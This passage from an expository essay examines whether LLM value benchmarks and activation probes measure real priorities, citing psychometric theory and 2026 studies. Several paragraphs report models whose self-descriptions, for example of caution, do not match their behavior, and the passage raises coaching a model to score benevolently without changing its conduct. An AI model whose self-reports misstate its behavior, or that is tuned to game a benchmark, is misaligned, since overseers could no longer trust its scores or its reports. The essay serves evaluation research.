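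Researchers can also rewrite the items so that opposing values share most of their words. For example, "She spends her weekends helping her friends succeed" favors benevolence, while "She spends her weekends making sure she succeeds" favors achievement. If the opposition still appeared in both the answers and the activations, vocabulary couldn't explain it. Reblitz-Richardson's matched non-moral sentences address a related problem, the effect of contrasting marked text with neutral text.

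Even with these controls for wording, a model could understand which values conflict without having priorities of its own. To test for priorities separately, researchers would have to change them while leaving the model's understanding intact. They could train two copies of a model on games that never mention values, rewarding one for generous choices and the other for selfish ones. After confirming that the copies also behave differently in new games, they would give both the questionnaire without a persona. If the scores measure priorities, the generous copy should score higher than the selfish one on benevolence and lower on power. If they measure only an understanding of the concepts, the two copies should score about the same. In both cases, the copies' answers could still produce the same circular arrangement of values.

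### Knowing how values are related and having priorities

A model that encodes the full circle could still rank the values in almost any order. The table shows the usual centered scores of two invented models on four values.

| Value | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 1.2 | −1.4 |
| Universalism | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| Achievement | −0.7 | 0.9 |
| Power | −1.4 | 1.3 |

Suppose that each persona raises or lowers these scores by the same amounts in both models. Correlations don't depend on the usual level of each score, so the two models have the same correlation matrix. The cosines between their value directions could also be the same. Every structural comparison would then give the same result for both models, even though benevolence scores highest in one and lowest in the other.

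The semantic theory of survey response makes the same distinction. *Culture Blind Leadership Research* explains that the theory predicts how items relate to each other, not how high people will score on them. We can tell from the meaning of the words that someone who rates one benevolence item highly will probably rate the next one highly too, but not whether they will rate the first one highly.

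Geometry can therefore support the way a benchmark groups and contrasts values without supporting its scores. For example, if a developer reports that both a model's answers and its value directions form the Schwartz circle, that is evidence for the benchmark's categories but not for the claim that the model cares more about benevolence than about power.

Activations can't supply the missing levels, because projections of a model's ordinary responses onto different value directions have no common zero point or unit. A probe's constant *b* depends on the texts used to train it, and a stronger contrast between those texts gives a longer difference-in-means vector. A reading of 2 for benevolence and 1 for power therefore doesn't show that the model puts benevolence first. Dilemmas and games with real trade-offs are better evidence of priorities, because the model has to give up some of one value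 to get more of another.

The value structure restricts how scores can change together from their usual levels, but it doesn't determine those levels. If personas move a model's scores around a strict circle, a persona that raises benevolence far above its usual level can't raise achievement equally far. A benchmark result that showed both rising equally far would be worth rechecking.

### Judging a benchmark by behavior

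Some benchmark users can reasonably ignore the model's activations. A company choosing a model to advise patients may only want to know whether a higher benevolence score means better treatment of patients. Once it knows that, it has little reason to care whether the activations match the benchmark's value structure. The psychologist Anne Anastasi took a similar position on tests for people. Cronbach and Meehl quote her as calling any claim that a test measures something beyond its criterion "pure speculation".

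Two studies from 2026 show how demanding this standard is. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from the study on steering risk-taking, compared two kinds of questionnaire in 11 models. One measured the Big Five personality traits with general items, such as whether the model is cautious. The other was based on the Theory of Planned Behavior and measured attitudes and intentions about a particular action, such as turning over cards carefully in a specific game. The models then did four tasks. The table shows the correlations within models for the Theory of Planned Behavior questionnaire, and how well the models' behavior in one conversation predicted their behavior in another.

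| Task | Questionnaire and task in one conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of behavior across conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy (giving in to others' views) | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The Big Five predicted almost nothing, even in a shared conversation. Only three of 88 correlations were statistically significant, and two of those had the wrong sign. The specific questionnaire did better, but models tended to adopt whatever policy its questions covered, so in a shared conversation it worked partly as an instruction. In separate conversations, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive overall correlation.

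Kocielnik and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.40 in shared conversations, which is close to what psychologists find in people. This average excludes implicit bias, and including it lowers the average to 0.25. They argue that the negative correlation for bias fits their theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. Still, models with a stronger stated intention to avoid bias in a given run showed more of it. Someone choosing a model could use such a score to predict behavior if they knew its meaning was reversed, but would be misled if they read it at face value.

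Personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75 percent of model-task combinations, but they did not restore the link between self-reports and behavior in any model that had lost it. This matters for value benchmarks because personas also produce some of the clearest circles in models' answers. The study didn't use the PVQ, but it is closer to the Big Five than to the specific questionnaire, since it describes general goals rather than one action in one setting.

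The other study, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), looked at differences between models. Contreras wrote 300 items about things that language models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five factors that were almost the same in both halves of the data and had a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93. This structure is excellent by the usual internal standards.

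The models' scores on the five factors predicted their behavior poorly. The models wrote 2,500 responses to everyday requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The average correlation between the scores and these ratings was 0.09 (95 percent interval −0.07 to 0.18). The human ratings weren't just noise, because their average correlation with ratings by other language models was 0.51. Self-described caution had a correlation of −0.14 with the human ratings of caution, which were the most reliable of the five sets. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but with only 25 models its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70.

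The behavioral evidence is also limited, because the requests covered each factor with only four prompts. A different set might reveal more of the behavior described in the models' answers. But when Contreras measured the same characteristics with short scenarios, the ranking of the models was unrelated to their ranking on the questionnaire's direct items. The structure of the answers was therefore highly repeatable within one format, but this doesn't show that the scores described the models more generally.

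For responsiveness, a factor about being engaged and helpful, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04) in a single uncorrected test. If it holds up, it supports Campbell and Fiske's demand for independent methods, because two automated measures can agree with each other but not with people's ratings. Han and colleagues' free-text PVQ scores could have the same problem, since GPT-4o assigned them.

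Cronbach and Meehl replied to Anastasi that test users often need predictions about situations nobody has tested. A counselor may have to predict how a client will cope with something unusual, so knowing that a test correlates with palm sweating isn't enough. Developers likewise need to predict how a model will handle requests they didn't foresee. Evidence from activations could help if it showed that the same internal feature affects both the questionnaire answers and many kinds of behavior. So far, the steering study on risk-taking has found largely separate directions for self-reports and behavior, which suggests the opposite.

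Coaching is another reason to look beyond one correlation. Cronbach and Meehl distinguish coaching that improves a pupil's thinking from coaching that improves only test-taking. Likewise, a developer could train a model to give benevolent answers on the PVQ without changing how it treats people. A benchmark validated on older models could then give this model a high score that does not predict its behavior. New behavioral tests would show this directly, while activations might help explain why the score no longer predicts behavior.

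Researchers should test whether a benchmark predicts behavior by measuring behavior, whatever the activations show. Activations are more useful for explaining why a model gives certain answers, or for judging whether a known correlation is likely to hold in other settings.

### Validating the probe

Comparing a questionnaire with a probe assumes that the probe is a good standard, and it may not be. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar problem with a test for "compulsive rigidity" that involves counting dots on a figure. The obvious standard for this test is a psychiatrist's rating, but the psychiatrist might rate a relaxed patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a blotter on the desk. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening a blotter, so when the test and the rating disagree, there is no reason to automatically trust the rating.

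Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They studied probes for grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun. In a control task, each word gets a random label that it keeps wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing which label goes with which word. They called the difference between the two results selectivity:

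*selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task*

A probe that scores 95 percent on the real task and 90 percent on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points. Its high accuracy may mostly reflect its ability to learn arbitrary labels.

For value structure, a control also has to preserve the relationships among the labels. In Abootorabi and colleagues' data, a suitable control would move each argument's full set of value labels to a randomly chosen argument. Benevolence and universalism would still share as many texts as before, but the texts would have nothing to do with either value. Any circle that remained would come from the overlap between labels.

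As a control, Hsu and colleagues shuffled the students' scores 100 times, so that the scores no longer belonged to the right activations, and repeated a version of their probe analysis. The slope relating the probes' correlations to the human ones fell from 1.96 to an average of 0.70, rather than to zero. One likely reason is that the shuffling kept each student's scores together, which preserved the correlations between scores. Probes trained on correlated labels can make correlated predictions even when the activations contain no information about the student. None of the shuffled slopes reached 1.96, so the activations did add information, but without the control a slope of 0.70 would have looked like considerable structure.

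Passing such a control doesn't show that a probe measures the intended value. If texts about power are mostly about politics, a probe for power could be highly selective but detect only politics. It would help to test the probe on texts about power in families or sports teams, and to check whether its readings predict choices that the questionnaire doesn't predict.

A new measure can become better than the one first used to check it. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people could at first check only against their own sense of hot and cold. People came to trust the thermometer more because its readings were more consistent and fitted physical laws more closely. Value probes have not reached that point, because the directions they find can still depend heavily on the choice of texts.
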